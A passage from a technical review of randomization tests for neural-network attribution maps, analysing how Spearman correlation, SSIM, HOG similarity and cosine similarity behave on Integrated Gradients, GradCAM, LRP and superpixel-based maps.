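This is the Pearson correlation of the logarithms, so it only approximates the Spearman correlation, but it shows what raises or lowers the plateau. If every non-zero pixel were equally bright, $V_x$ would be 0 and so would the correlation. The more the brightness varies, the more the image determines which products are large. For normally distributed random factors, $V_u$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, so a $V_x$ of 1 gives a correlation of 0.45 and a $V_x$ of 4 gives 0.76. A $V_x$ of 1 means brightness typically varies by a factor of about 2.7, which is plausible for handwritten strokes with bright centres and faint edges.

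Adebayo and colleagues ran much the same experiment on ImageNet photographs for their NeurIPS paper. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and found that the photograph dominated the products even as they increased the noise. A reviewer had expected that enough noise would change the rank correlation on ImageNet, but it won't if all the random factors grow in proportion. Making every factor ten times larger makes every product ten times larger, so the ranks stay the same. Only a wider relative spread among the factors would hide the photograph.

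The calibration in the NeurIPS paper did not account for this effect. It compared IG maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise and found an average absolute rank correlation of 0.0006. An IG map from a random network still contains the photograph, unlike the noise, so 0.0006 greatly underestimates the correlation to expect between IG maps from two unrelated networks.

### Photographs, sentences and weather maps

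Photographs have few exactly black pixels, so they allow a test of the multiplier with few shared zeros. *Playing the network backward* reports absolute Spearman correlations between trained and randomized networks, averaged over 565 ImageNet photographs, for two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The last row of the table shows LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input.

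| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| IG | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

Both methods that involve the input score higher than the plain gradient on all three networks, as the multiplier explanation predicts. But IG scores between 0.2 and 0.3, versus nearly 1 in the full MNIST comparison, so most of the MNIST figure must be due to the black background. The scores are also below the 0.424 for random vectors. This may be because real gradients, unlike evenly spread noise, are large in some regions and small in others. If those regions differ between the two networks, $V_u$ goes up and the correlation goes down. The experimenters also kept the trained normalization layers and some parts of the transformer, so the networks were not completely random.

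For text, the multiplier seems to matter much less. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomized it from the top down. The median Spearman correlation was close to zero for IG with and without the multiplier, although the correlations varied more between trials than they did for images. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over that list to get one score per word. They suggest that positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, leaving little of the input's pattern.

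In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied IG to a weather-forecasting network, using the average climate as the baseline. They rejected Spearman correlation because most grid points have almost no influence on a local forecast, and they expected the near-zero scores to inflate it. This is a good reason to avoid it on absolute maps, but a weaker one for signed maps like theirs, where near-zero scores fall in the middle of the ranking and add little to the correlation as long as the signs are balanced.

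Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead and compared the trained network with five fully randomized copies. IG did fairly well, because the trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled each other. The maps also had almost no correlation with the weather data itself. But when they added up the absolute scores for each weather variable and ranked the variables, the ranking partly followed the size of the input values, for the random networks as well as the trained one. So the effect of IG's input multiplier is visible once the signs are removed, even though IG passes this test.

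### The argument that IG is insensitive to the weights

The workshop paper's case against IG rests on four premises:

1. On MNIST, absolute IG maps from trained and randomized networks have a rank correlation close to 1.
2. If the correlation stays that high, the map owes little to the learned weights.
3. Signs don't matter when judging whether two maps give the same explanation.
4. The two maps look the same to a viewer.

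Nobody disputes the measurement itself, which Sundararajan and Taly reproduced.

The inference from a high correlation to an insensitive method is much weaker. With 80% shared zeros, even two maps that ranked a digit's pixels in opposite orders would have a correlation of 0.97. The blank background isn't evidence about a particular network, because a black pixel can't contribute anything relative to a black baseline in any network. This holds even though, as a critic of IG could point out, the background is part of the map that viewers see.

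If IG were applied to the linear model from the NeurIPS paper with a mid-grey baseline, black and white pixels would be equally far from the baseline, so the multiplier would have the same size for both. An absolute IG map with random weights would then show almost no digit, only faint gaps at the grey edges of the strokes. The reviewer of the NeurIPS paper saw the special role of zero as the real problem. Black may well mean "nothing here" in a drawing of a digit, but in a photograph it is a colour like any other. For that reviewer, this was the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input, and the similarity under randomization was a side effect.

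The correlation is still 0.4 when the shared zeros are left out, and the two sides agree about the cause. Sundararajan and Taly describe the multiplier as a non-random component that limits how low the correlation can go. This explains the 0.4 without relying on anything the network has learned, but it also means that part of the ranking comes from the image. A defender of IG can say that the image should affect the ranking, because in a linear model pixel $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ to the output. With equal weights, a bright pixel therefore contributes more than a dim one, whether or not the network has been trained. A critic can accept this and still object that a viewer sees only the product and can't tell which part of the pattern comes from the weights. For this reason, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

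Sundararajan and Taly consider the absolute values crucial to the workshop result, because the signed correlation drops to zero even when all the black pixels are included. Their objection to the third premise is sound where a sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. But the zero correlation supports IG less than it appears to, because random output weights bring the average signed correlation to zero anyway, and Binder and colleagues show that maps of pure noise easily do well in such tests.

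The premise about viewers is the hardest to settle. Sundararajan and Taly point to two differences between trained and random networks that a heat map of absolute values hides. In signed displays, the trained network's map seems to highlight whole strokes of a digit, while the random networks' maps look broken up. The sum of the scores also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes random, but viewers can't see this because the software rescales each map to the full brightness range before displaying it.

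The shrinking total is weak evidence. IG scores are proportional to the output weights, so multiplying the random output weights by 100 would multiply the total by 100 without changing the ranking. Small totals are expected when those weights have a standard deviation of 0.01.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in the NeurIPS paper that rescaling the maps hides the total, but contend that this doesn't affect how people perceive them. They also answer the point about signs. They thought an analyst could mistake a shuffled-label map for a legitimate explanation because the digit was still visible in it. Neither paper tested this on viewers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and call for more work on how viewers interpret the difference.

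The four premises do not establish that IG is insensitive to the weights, because the non-zero scores change a great deal when the weights do. They better support the narrower claim that an absolute IG heat map of an MNIST digit mostly shows the digit, whichever network produced it. Sundararajan and Taly write that they have not shown local explanation methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper does not seem to show that they are untrustworthy. They tested only IG on MNIST, but they suspect that the same problems affect other methods and tasks.

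## The structural similarity index on attribution maps

Unlike Spearman correlation, which doesn't depend on where the pixels are, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps one small neighbourhood at a time, so it can detect shared local patterns such as outlines. In the 2018 experiments, SSIM stayed high for IG and gradient × input while the signed Spearman correlation dropped to zero. Part of this disagreement may come from the SSIM formula, which behaves differently on attribution maps than on photographs.

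### The formula

Place a small window at the same position in two maps $A$ and $B$. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the mean scores inside the window, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the variances, and $s_{AB}$ the covariance. The score for that window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2s_{AB}}{C_2+s_A^2+s_B^2}.$$

The first factor, the mean term, compares the average levels of the two windows. The second, the variance-covariance term, compares how the scores vary around those averages. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1, and the SSIM of two whole maps is the average over all window positions.

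The constants are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the data range, the difference between the highest and lowest values a pixel can take. For an 8-bit photograph, $L$ is 255. For a map scaled to the range −1 to 1, $L$ is 2, which gives $C_1=0.0004$ and $C_2=0.0036$. The examples below use $L=2$ unless otherwise noted.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how people would rate the quality of a distorted photograph. They used an 11 × 11 window with Gaussian weights, so that pixels near the centre count most. An earlier version lacked the constants, which made it unstable in nearly flat parts of an image, where the denominators approach zero. Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary", but found that their results hardly depended on them. The index predicted human ratings of 344 compressed photographs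 better than the alternatives they tried.

The structural similarity index is defined for non-negative pixel values, which photographs always have but signed attribution maps do not. The index is also meant to give little weight to changes in lighting. An evenly brightened photograph of a boat scored 0.99 against the original, while a blurred copy with the same mean squared error scored 0.71.

SSIM is less tolerant of small shifts in attribution maps, because their scores cluster around zero. Suppose a window has identical scores in both maps, with a mean of zero. Adding 0.05 to every score in one map leaves the ranks unchanged, so the Spearman correlation within the window is still 1, but the mean term drops to 0.0004/0.0029 and SSIM falls to 0.14. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) describes the same sensitivity in the dark parts of photographs. A plain black image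 and a plain dark grey one with a brightness of 26 out of 255 have an SSIM of almost zero.

### Faint maps look alike

The constants have the opposite effect on maps with very small scores. Take two windows with a mean of zero and no covariance, so that neither predicts anything about the other. The mean term is then $C_1/C_1=1$, and as *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020) notes for zero-mean images in general, only the other term is left. If both windows have standard deviation $\sigma$,

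$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2+C_2}.$$

This should be close to zero for unrelated maps, and it is when the scores are large. When the scores are small, $C_2$ dominates both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is close to 1.

| Standard deviation in both windows | SSIM with $L=1$ | SSIM with $L=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
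| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The mean of a window in real noise is rarely exactly zero, which lowers these SSIM scores somewhat. For 5 × 5 windows of independent, normally distributed attribution values and $L=2$, the average SSIM is about 0.93 when the values have a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 0.003 when it is 0.3.

Scaling can accidentally make a map faint, which raises its SSIM with an unrelated map. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, and one common way to do this is to divide by the largest absolute score. In a map of 299 × 299 pixels of normally distributed noise, the largest score is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so dividing by it leaves a standard deviation of about 0.22. Two unrelated maps scaled this way have an SSIM of at most about 0.04. If each map also has a single pixel with a score of 100 standard deviations, dividing by that score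 shrinks the standard deviation of the other pixels to 0.01, and SSIM rises to more than 0.9. The two extreme pixels don't have to be in the same place, because each affects only the few windows that contain it.

Unrelated maps get a high score only if both are faint. If one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.3, the sum of the variances is large and the score is 0.04. To calibrate SSIM in the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient maps with random Gaussian maps and got an average of 0.0003. The random maps presumably weren't faint, so this result doesn't rule out a high score for two unrelated faint maps.

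A window where both maps are exactly zero scores 1. If 60% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest score 0.02, the overall SSIM is 0.61. This resembles the effect of shared zeros on absolute Spearman correlation, except that near-zero attributions inflate SSIM almost as much as exact zeros do.

### Smooth maps and GradCAM

A map with large scores can also count as faint if the scores change slowly, because SSIM measures variance only inside a small window. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared an image that fades evenly from dark to light with its mirror image. The two slope in opposite directions everywhere, so their local correlation is −1. The structure component of the original three-factor formula is this correlation with a constant added to the numerator and denominator. It was 0.86 at 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16. The fade is steeper in the smaller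 images, so the variance inside each window is larger relative to the constant.

This may explain an odd result in the 2018 experiments. GradCAM passed overall, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its SSIM scores clustered at the top with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the two methods that failed. The SSIM curves alone would have given no reason to pass it.

GradCAM's maps are very smooth. The last convolutional layer of Inception v3 has only 8 × 8 positions, so stretching its map to 299 × 299 pixels puts about 37 pixels between neighbouring grid points. If the score changes by 0.5 over that distance, the standard deviation inside a 5 × 5 window, the size used in the study, is only about 0.02. The variance-covariance term is then 1 if the randomized map slopes the same way as the original, but still 0.83 if it slopes at a right angle and 0.67 if it slopes in the opposite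 direction.

That leaves only the mean term to reflect the change, and it drops only modestly as long as both means are well above zero. Means of 0.3 and 0.6, for example, give 0.80. A GradCAM map could therefore change a good deal and keep a high SSIM. The mean term does drop sharply where a region goes from clearly positive values to zero, so smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a high SSIM. But smoothness does make GradCAM's SSIM hard to compare with that of a grainy gradient map.

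### A map and its own negative

Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM without taking absolute values, so their SSIM results depend on sign, but not in a consistent way.

Take a patch in which half the pixels score 0 and the other half 0.2. Its mean and its standard deviation are both 0.1. Its negative has a mean of −0.1, the same standard deviation, and a covariance with the original of −0.01. The two terms are

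$$\frac{-0.02+0.0004}{0.02+0.0004}=-0.96 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-0.02+0.0036}{0.02+0.0036}=-0.69.$$

When the structural similarity index compares the patch with its negative, the mean term and the covariance term are both negative, so their product is positive. The score is 0.67, even though every attribution has the opposite sign. An unrelated patch with the same mean and standard deviation as the original would score only 0.15. If we subtract the mean from the patch first, the mean term is 1 and the score against the negative is −0.69.

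*DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to scientific data, points out that for non-negative pixels SSIM is negative only when the covariance is negative. The mean term can't turn negative in that case, so a negative SSIM reliably indicates opposite local patterns. On signed maps it doesn't. The table shows how a patch scores against its own negative for four combinations of mean and standard deviation:

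| Mean of the patch | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −0.86 | 0.67 |

When a map is compared with its negative and $L=2$, the mean term in each window is negative if the mean is more than about 0.014 away from zero, and the other term is negative if the standard deviation exceeds about 0.042. The window's score is negative only if exactly one term is negative. Positive and negative scores can then cancel when averaged over the map. If half the windows have a mean of 0.1 and half a mean of 0, all with a standard deviation of 0.1, the whole map scores about −0.01 against its negative, as if the two were unrelated.

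The same property helps explain why SSIM and signed correlation disagree after randomization. Negating one of the maps changes the sign of a correlation but may not change the sign of SSIM. In the earlier example, the network's gradient × input map is always the photograph or its negative. In a window where the photograph has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, SSIM is 1 when the map keeps its sign and 0.69 when the sign flips, so it averages 0.85 over many random draws, while the signed Spearman correlation averages 0. SSIM is arguably more useful here because its high average reflects the photograph's presence in every map, but the average is high because SSIM is largely insensitive to the reversal.

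Making the constants smaller solves only one of the two problems. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024), a study of measures for medical images, reports a proposal to set both constants to 0.00000001 for images scaled from 0 to 1, because the usual ones push the score towards 1. With these constants, two unrelated zero-mean windows with a standard deviation of 0.01 score almost 0, as they should. But the patch with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 now scores almost 1 against its negative. Without any constants, negating one map changes the sign of both terms, so their product stays the same.

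SSIM on signed maps is therefore not a reliable test of sign, and the high SSIM of the signed IG maps in 2018 isn't evidence that randomization preserved their signs. Taking absolute values first would make every pixel non-negative, as SSIM assumes, but would hide every sign reversal. Another option is to split each map into two non-negative maps, one with the positive scores and one with the sizes of the negative scores, and to run SSIM separately on the two positive maps and the two negative maps. Both comparisons then pair the patch of zeros and 0.2s with a blank patch, and each gives a score of 0.01.

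### Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier

In the Inception experiments of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Spearman correlation was close to zero for IG both with and without the input multiplier, but SSIM was only about half as high without it. IG with the multiplier therefore passes the randomization test when similarity is measured by Spearman correlation but does badly when it is measured by SSIM.

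The researchers repeated each stage of the randomization ten times with new random weights. From the third stage on, the maps showing only the averaged gradients looked random, but the maps that included the multiplier did not. This agrees with the SSIM scores, on which the researchers mainly rely. The Spearman result is weak evidence against those scores, because random output weights alone can produce it.

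The size of the SSIM gap is harder to interpret. A multiplier can raise SSIM by making the same regions faint in both maps, even if the maps have no covariance in any window. Suppose the averaged gradients are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, which gives an SSIM of 0.15. Now suppose we multiply both maps by a photograph in which a fifth of the windows have brightness 0.1 and the rest have brightness 1. In the dark windows, the standard deviation drops to 0.01 and SSIM rises to 0.95, while the bright windows stay at 0.15. The overall score is 0.31, about twice what it was. The multiplier causes this increase, and the position of the dark regions comes from the image, but a doubled SSIM doesn't necessarily mean that a viewer could see the same outlines in both maps.

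Numerical error could also have affected the similarity scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which for full IG is roughly the squared gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the logit, which should be equal. Averaged over ten images, infidelity was 2.8 for the trained network, about 1,200 after the second stage and 12.7 million after the third. The outputs of the random networks may have been larger, which would account for some of this increase. The researchers think the gradients became noisier, which made their approximation of the integral less accurate. If so, part of any drop in similarity comes from poorly computed maps rather than from IG's dependence on the learned weights.

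Their description of the image experiments does not give the data range, window size or scaling used for SSIM. In the table for faint maps, changing the data range from $L=2$ to $L=1$ halves the score at a standard deviation of 0.03. This does not undermine the comparison between the two versions of IG if both used the same $L$, but the comparison would still depend on how faint each version was after scaling.

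### Settings to report

An SSIM score for two attribution maps can't be interpreted or reproduced without five pieces of information.

- The data range $L$. Software doesn't settle this for attribution maps. scikit-image's *Image data types and what they mean*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, allows images stored as decimal numbers to run either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1, which would make $L$ either 2 or 1. A worked example in the same library, scikit-image's *Structural similarity index*, takes $L$ from the highest and lowest values in the image itself. On an attribution map, a single extreme pixel would then inflate the constants.

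- How the maps were scaled. Multiplying both maps and $L$ by the same number changes nothing, as *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* points out, but scaling the maps separately does. Take a zero-mean window with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a copy of it at a tenth of the strength. Their correlation is 1, yet their SSIM is 0.23. The experimenter has to decide whether a change in overall strength should count, and say so. Subtracting the mean from a map needs reporting too, because it moves the zero point and can change the sign of the mean term.

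- The window, including its size, its weighting and the resolution of the maps. The 2018 study used a width of 5 pixels, while Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*, the documentation of another common implementation, lists a Gaussian window of width 11 as the default. An 11 × 11 window doesn't fit on a 7 × 7 GradCAM map at all, so the map has to be enlarged first, and the method of enlargement determines how smooth it is.

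- The constants. The factors 0.01 and 0.03 are conventional, but someone who has replaced them with much smaller ones will get low scores for faint unrelated maps and high scores for reversed ones.

- How the colour channels were handled. People often convert colour images to grey before computing SSIM, using weights that reflect how bright each colour looks to the eye. Applied to an attribution map, those weights would count a score in the green channel about five times as much as the same score in the blue channel, for no reason connected with the network. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller advise against using SSIM on colour images altogether. For attribution maps, the experimenter can merge the channels by a stated rule or compute SSIM for each channel separately and average the three results.

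## Histogram-of-gradients similarity

HOG similarity compares the direction and strength of edges in each part of two attribution maps. Dalal and Triggs designed the underlying descriptor to find people in photographs (*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, 2005). With a linear classifier, it separated pedestrians from backgrounds almost perfectly on an existing dataset. They found that it worked best with fine distinctions between edge directions, fairly coarse distinctions between positions, and strong normalization of local contrast. These choices help a detector recognize a person's outline under different lighting, but they also make the measure insensitive to some changes that matter in attribution maps.

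### From a map to a descriptor

The gradients in the name are spatial gradients, which describe how the score changes from one pixel of the map to the next, whereas the network's gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ describes how the logit changes when an input pixel changes. Below, "slope" means the spatial gradient of the map.

The calculation has five steps:

1. At row $i$ and column $j$ of a map $A$, compute the horizontal slope $d_h=A_{i,j+1}-A_{i,j-1}$ and the vertical slope $d_v=A_{i+1,j}-A_{i-1,j}$.
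2. Convert them into a strength, $\sqrt{d_h^2+d_v^2}$, and an orientation, the angle of $(d_h,d_v)$ modulo 180 degrees. A boundary between a left and a right region has orientation 0, and a boundary between an upper and a lower region has orientation 90.
3. Divide the map into square cells and make a histogram for each, usually with nine bins of 20 degrees. Each pixel adds its strength to the bin for its orientation. Course notes from Duke University describe a version in which a pixel splits its contribution between the two nearest bins, so that a slight change of angle has only a slight effect. scikit-image puts the whole contribution in one bin.
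4. Group neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks and divide the histograms in each block by the block's overall size. As scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients* explains, each cell then appears several times in the result, with different normalizations.
5. Join all the blocks into one long list of numbers, the descriptor.

HOG similarity is the Pearson correlation between the descriptors of the two maps.

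In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues used scikit-image with cells of 16 × 16 pixels, on signed maps scaled to the range from −1 to 1. The scikit-image reference page *skimage 0.17.2* lists nine bins and blocks of 3 × 3 cells as defaults. With those settings, a 299 × 299 map has 18 × 18 whole cells and 16 × 16 blocks, which gives 20,736 numbers. They don't name the rule they used for normalizing blocks. The reference page lists the default as L2-Hys, which divides by the root of the sum of squares, caps large values and divides again, but the description on the same page says that the code divides by the plain sum.

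The range of a map's scores has little effect on HOG similarity, because block normalization removes the scale. Adding a constant to every score, which sharply lowered SSIM in an earlier example, has no effect because the differences between neighboring pixels stay the same. A single extreme pixel can make a whole map faint and so inflate SSIM, but it affects only the few HOG blocks that contain it.

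### Small shifts

If a vertical line one pixel wide moves from column 24 to column 27 of an otherwise zero 48 × 48 map, the old and new lines share no pixels, so the Pearson correlation of the scores is −0.02. But both lines lie in the same 16-pixel cells, so the histograms are identical and HOG similarity is 1.

The tolerance depends on where the cell boundaries are. If the line starts in column 31, the same move takes it into the next cells, and HOG similarity falls to −0.04. Over a whole map of fine-grained noise, these cases average out. A sideways shift of $d$ pixels leaves a fraction $1-d/16$ of each cell's pixels in the same cell, so HOG similarity is about $1-d/16$. That is 0.94 for a one-pixel shift and 0.5 for an eight-pixel shift. The one-pixel shift would reduce the Spearman correlation to almost zero.

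This tolerance makes HOG similarity match visual impression more closely than pixelwise correlation does, but it also means that the measure ignores where an edge lies within a cell.

### A map and its negative

Negating a map reverses both slopes at every pixel. The strength stays the same, and the angle changes by 180 degrees, which the modulo step removes. A map and its negative therefore have the same descriptor, and their HOG similarity is 1. Keeping the signs in the maps, as the 2018 study did, doesn't help the measure detect a complete reversal.

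In the earlier network whose gradient × input map is always the photograph or its negative, HOG similarity is 1 for every draw of the weights. The score correctly indicates that every map contains the photograph, but not whether evidence for the class has become evidence against it.

A descriptor with bins over the full 360 degrees would detect the reversal of a single edge but not of a thin line. The gradients on the two sides of a thin line point in opposite directions, so reversing the line would only swap their bins.

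If only part of a map changes sign, the effect depends on the scores next to that part. In the table, each patch repeats one row of six pixels, and the three rightmost pixels in the row change sign. The last two columns give the horizontal slope at the two middle pixels.

| Row before | Row after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | −2 |
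| (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1, −2, −2, −2) | 1 | −3 |

The flip creates an edge in the first patch and removes one in the second. It leaves the descriptor of the third unchanged. In the fourth, the edge becomes three times as strong but keeps its orientation, so if it is the only edge in the block, normalization removes the change. HOG similarity on signed maps therefore detects a local sign flip where the map was flat, but can miss one along an existing edge. If the experimenter takes absolute values first, the new edge in the first patch also disappears.

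### Why shared outlines raise the score

In the earlier linear model with random weights, the gradient × input map is $x\odot w'$. If a black pixel is directly to the left of a bright shape with a vertical edge, the pixels above it, below it and to its left are also black and score zero. Its vertical slope is therefore zero, and its horizontal slope is the score of its bright neighbour on the right. The orientation is 0 degrees whether that neighbour's random weight is positive or negative, so the outline has the same orientation in every random network's map.

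Inside the shape, random weights produce random orientations, but the strength of the slopes still depends on the photograph. Suppose brightness is constant within each cell and typically differs by 30% between the cells of a block, and the weights are normally distributed. With 16 × 16 cells and nine bins, two independent sets of weights give a HOG similarity of about 0.65, even though the orientations inside the cells are unrelated.

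Blank regions have an even larger effect. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the entries is zero in both descriptors, and the other entries vary independently around a common mean, with a standard deviation of $k$ times that mean. The Pearson correlation is then

$$\frac{p}{p+k^2}.$$

For Gaussian noise with these settings, $k$ is about 0.21. Two noise maps that are blank in the same fifth of the picture have a HOG similarity of about 0.82, or 0.92 if they share a blank half. Without shared blanks the formula gives zero, which agrees with the 2018 calibration on Gaussian noise. Unlike with SSIM, the shared region has to be exactly or almost exactly flat, because block normalization amplifies faint noise to the same strength as the rest of the map.

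HOG similarity is a reasonable way to test whether a viewer would see the same shapes before and after randomization. This matters because a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as an explanation of why the network recognized a bird, a form of confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warn about in their 2018 study. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced maps that looked much like those of the full photograph.

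Histogram-of-gradients similarity is a poor way to find out whether the learned weights determine which shapes get high scores, or whether a shape counts for or against the class. Two maps can have the same outlines but differ in which shapes score high and in the sign of those scores.

### HOG and Spearman on the same maps

*Playing the network backward* (May 2026) reports both HOG similarity and the absolute Spearman correlations discussed earlier for the same randomized networks and the same 565 photographs. The photographs come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

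The paper describes attribution as a game between two players who move backward through the network from the output. At each unit they choose which input to follow, and the turn passes to the opponent when the weight is negative. The attribution map records how much weight the paths carry to each pixel. One version, the Routing Game, reproduces αβ-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Another form, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions.

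The comparison also includes LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide the photograph into about 80 patches of similar colour, called superpixels. They replace different combinations of patches with a plain colour, measure the network's output and give each patch a single score.

| Method | VGG-16: Spearman | VGG-16: HOG | ResNet-50: Spearman | ResNet-50: HOG | ViT-B/16: Spearman | ViT-B/16: HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
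| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| GradCAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 | – | – |
| IG | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| Routing Game (αβ-LRP) | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0 (constant) | 0 (constant) | 0.248 | 0.861 |
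| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0 (constant) | 0 (constant) | 0.131 | 0.867 |

Under both measures, the gradient and GradCAM change most and IG keeps some structure. KernelSHAP's ranking differs sharply between the two measures. On VGG-16, its Spearman correlation is lower than that of IG or LRP-ε, but its HOG similarity is the highest in the table.

According to the paper, the maps share the photograph's edges because the superpixels are drawn from it. Each map is flat inside a superpixel and changes only at the boundaries, which are the same for every network. The modulo step adds to the effect, because a boundary has the same orientation whichever of its two superpixels scores higher. Two maps can therefore look similar to HOG even when they highlight different superpixels. Spearman correlation is the better measure here for comparing which superpixels matter, since a HOG similarity of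 0.87 mostly reflects how the method divides up the image.

The measures also disagree about LRP-γ, and the direction depends on the network. On VGG-16 it keeps little of the ranking and much of the edge structure, while on ResNet-50 it keeps more of the ranking than of the edges. Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 has a Spearman correlation of −0.502 and a HOG similarity of only 0.151. An exactly inverted map would have a HOG similarity of 1, so the randomized maps can't be inverted copies of the originals.

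The measures agree fairly well on individual images. At an intermediate stage of the randomization, the researchers ranked the images by how similar their maps stayed, once with each measure. Within a single method, the two rankings had correlations between 0.65 and 0.82. The researchers checked this only for the gradient and the Routing Game, so the measures may not agree as well for superpixel methods.

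The paper omits SSIM because, as Binder and colleagues showed, structure from the input can survive randomization and keep similarity scores deceptively high. That objection applies equally to HOG similarity, as the KernelSHAP scores illustrate.

### Constant maps

The scores of 0 for LIME and KernelSHAP on ResNet-50 are set by convention. The fully randomized network's output no longer depended on the superpixels, so both methods gave every patch the same score. A constant map has zero gradient everywhere, so its descriptor is all zeros and HOG similarity is undefined, as is Spearman correlation. *Playing the network backward* sets both to 0 and excludes these cases when it marks the score closest to zero for each network.

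A similarity score of 0 is defensible when a detailed map becomes constant, since the map has changed. But the convention would also give 0 to two identical constant maps, and it can distort averages. If half the images produced constant maps and the other half scored 0.86, the average would be 0.43, which describes neither group. Experimenters should therefore report the number of constant maps separately.

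### Similar maps from different paths

*Playing the network backward* also uses the Hellinger distance to compare the players' paths through the trained and randomized networks. This distance is 0 if the two networks give every path the same probability and 1 if they have no paths in common. During cascading randomization, it rises to about the level found for two independently randomized networks, between 0.94 and 1. The Routing Game's maps nevertheless keep a HOG similarity of 0.34 to 0.54. The paper concludes that the calculation depends on the weights and that some of this dependence is lost when the paths are reduced to one score per pixel.

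The strength of this evidence varies between networks. On VGG-16, the Routing Game distance is also 1.000 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so it couldn't go any higher after randomization. On ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, two photographs of the same class are about 0.79 apart, compared with 0.97 and 0.96 for two random networks, so the distance leaves room for an effect of the weights. The measure also ignores how much weight each path carries, although this weight affects the map. The researchers don't conclude from this result that the maps pass the test. Someone debugging a model sees only the map, and a change in the hidden paths doesn't make that map more informative.

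## Normalization, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

HOG similarity includes its own normalization, so the scale of the two maps hardly matters. With some other measures, the experimenter may have to bring the maps to a common scale first, because the saliency scores from a trained and a randomized network can differ by a large factor.

### What rescaling and shifting change

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(a_i-b_i)^2$ over all pixels, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of pixel $i$ in the two maps. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

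$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each map's mean from its scores. The table shows what happens when one map changes and the other stays the same.

| Measure | Multiply every score by a positive number | Add a constant to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | no change | no change |
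| Pearson correlation | no change | no change |
| Cosine similarity | no change | changes |
| SSIM | changes | changes |
| MSE | changes | changes |

Cosine similarity ignores scale, which can be a weakness. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, uses both cosine similarity and relative Euclidean distance to check whether repeated calculations of the same attributions agree. The relative distance is the size of the difference between two vectors divided by the size of one of them. If one vector is three times the other, the cosine is 1, but the distance relative to the shorter vector is 2. The paper requires a median cosine of at least 0.99 and a median distance of at most 0.10. The distance requirement is stricter, because any two vectors that close have a cosine of at least about 0.995.

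A saliency map's overall strength matters less in a randomization test, because it depends largely on the spread the experimenter chooses for the random weights.

### Dividing by the largest score

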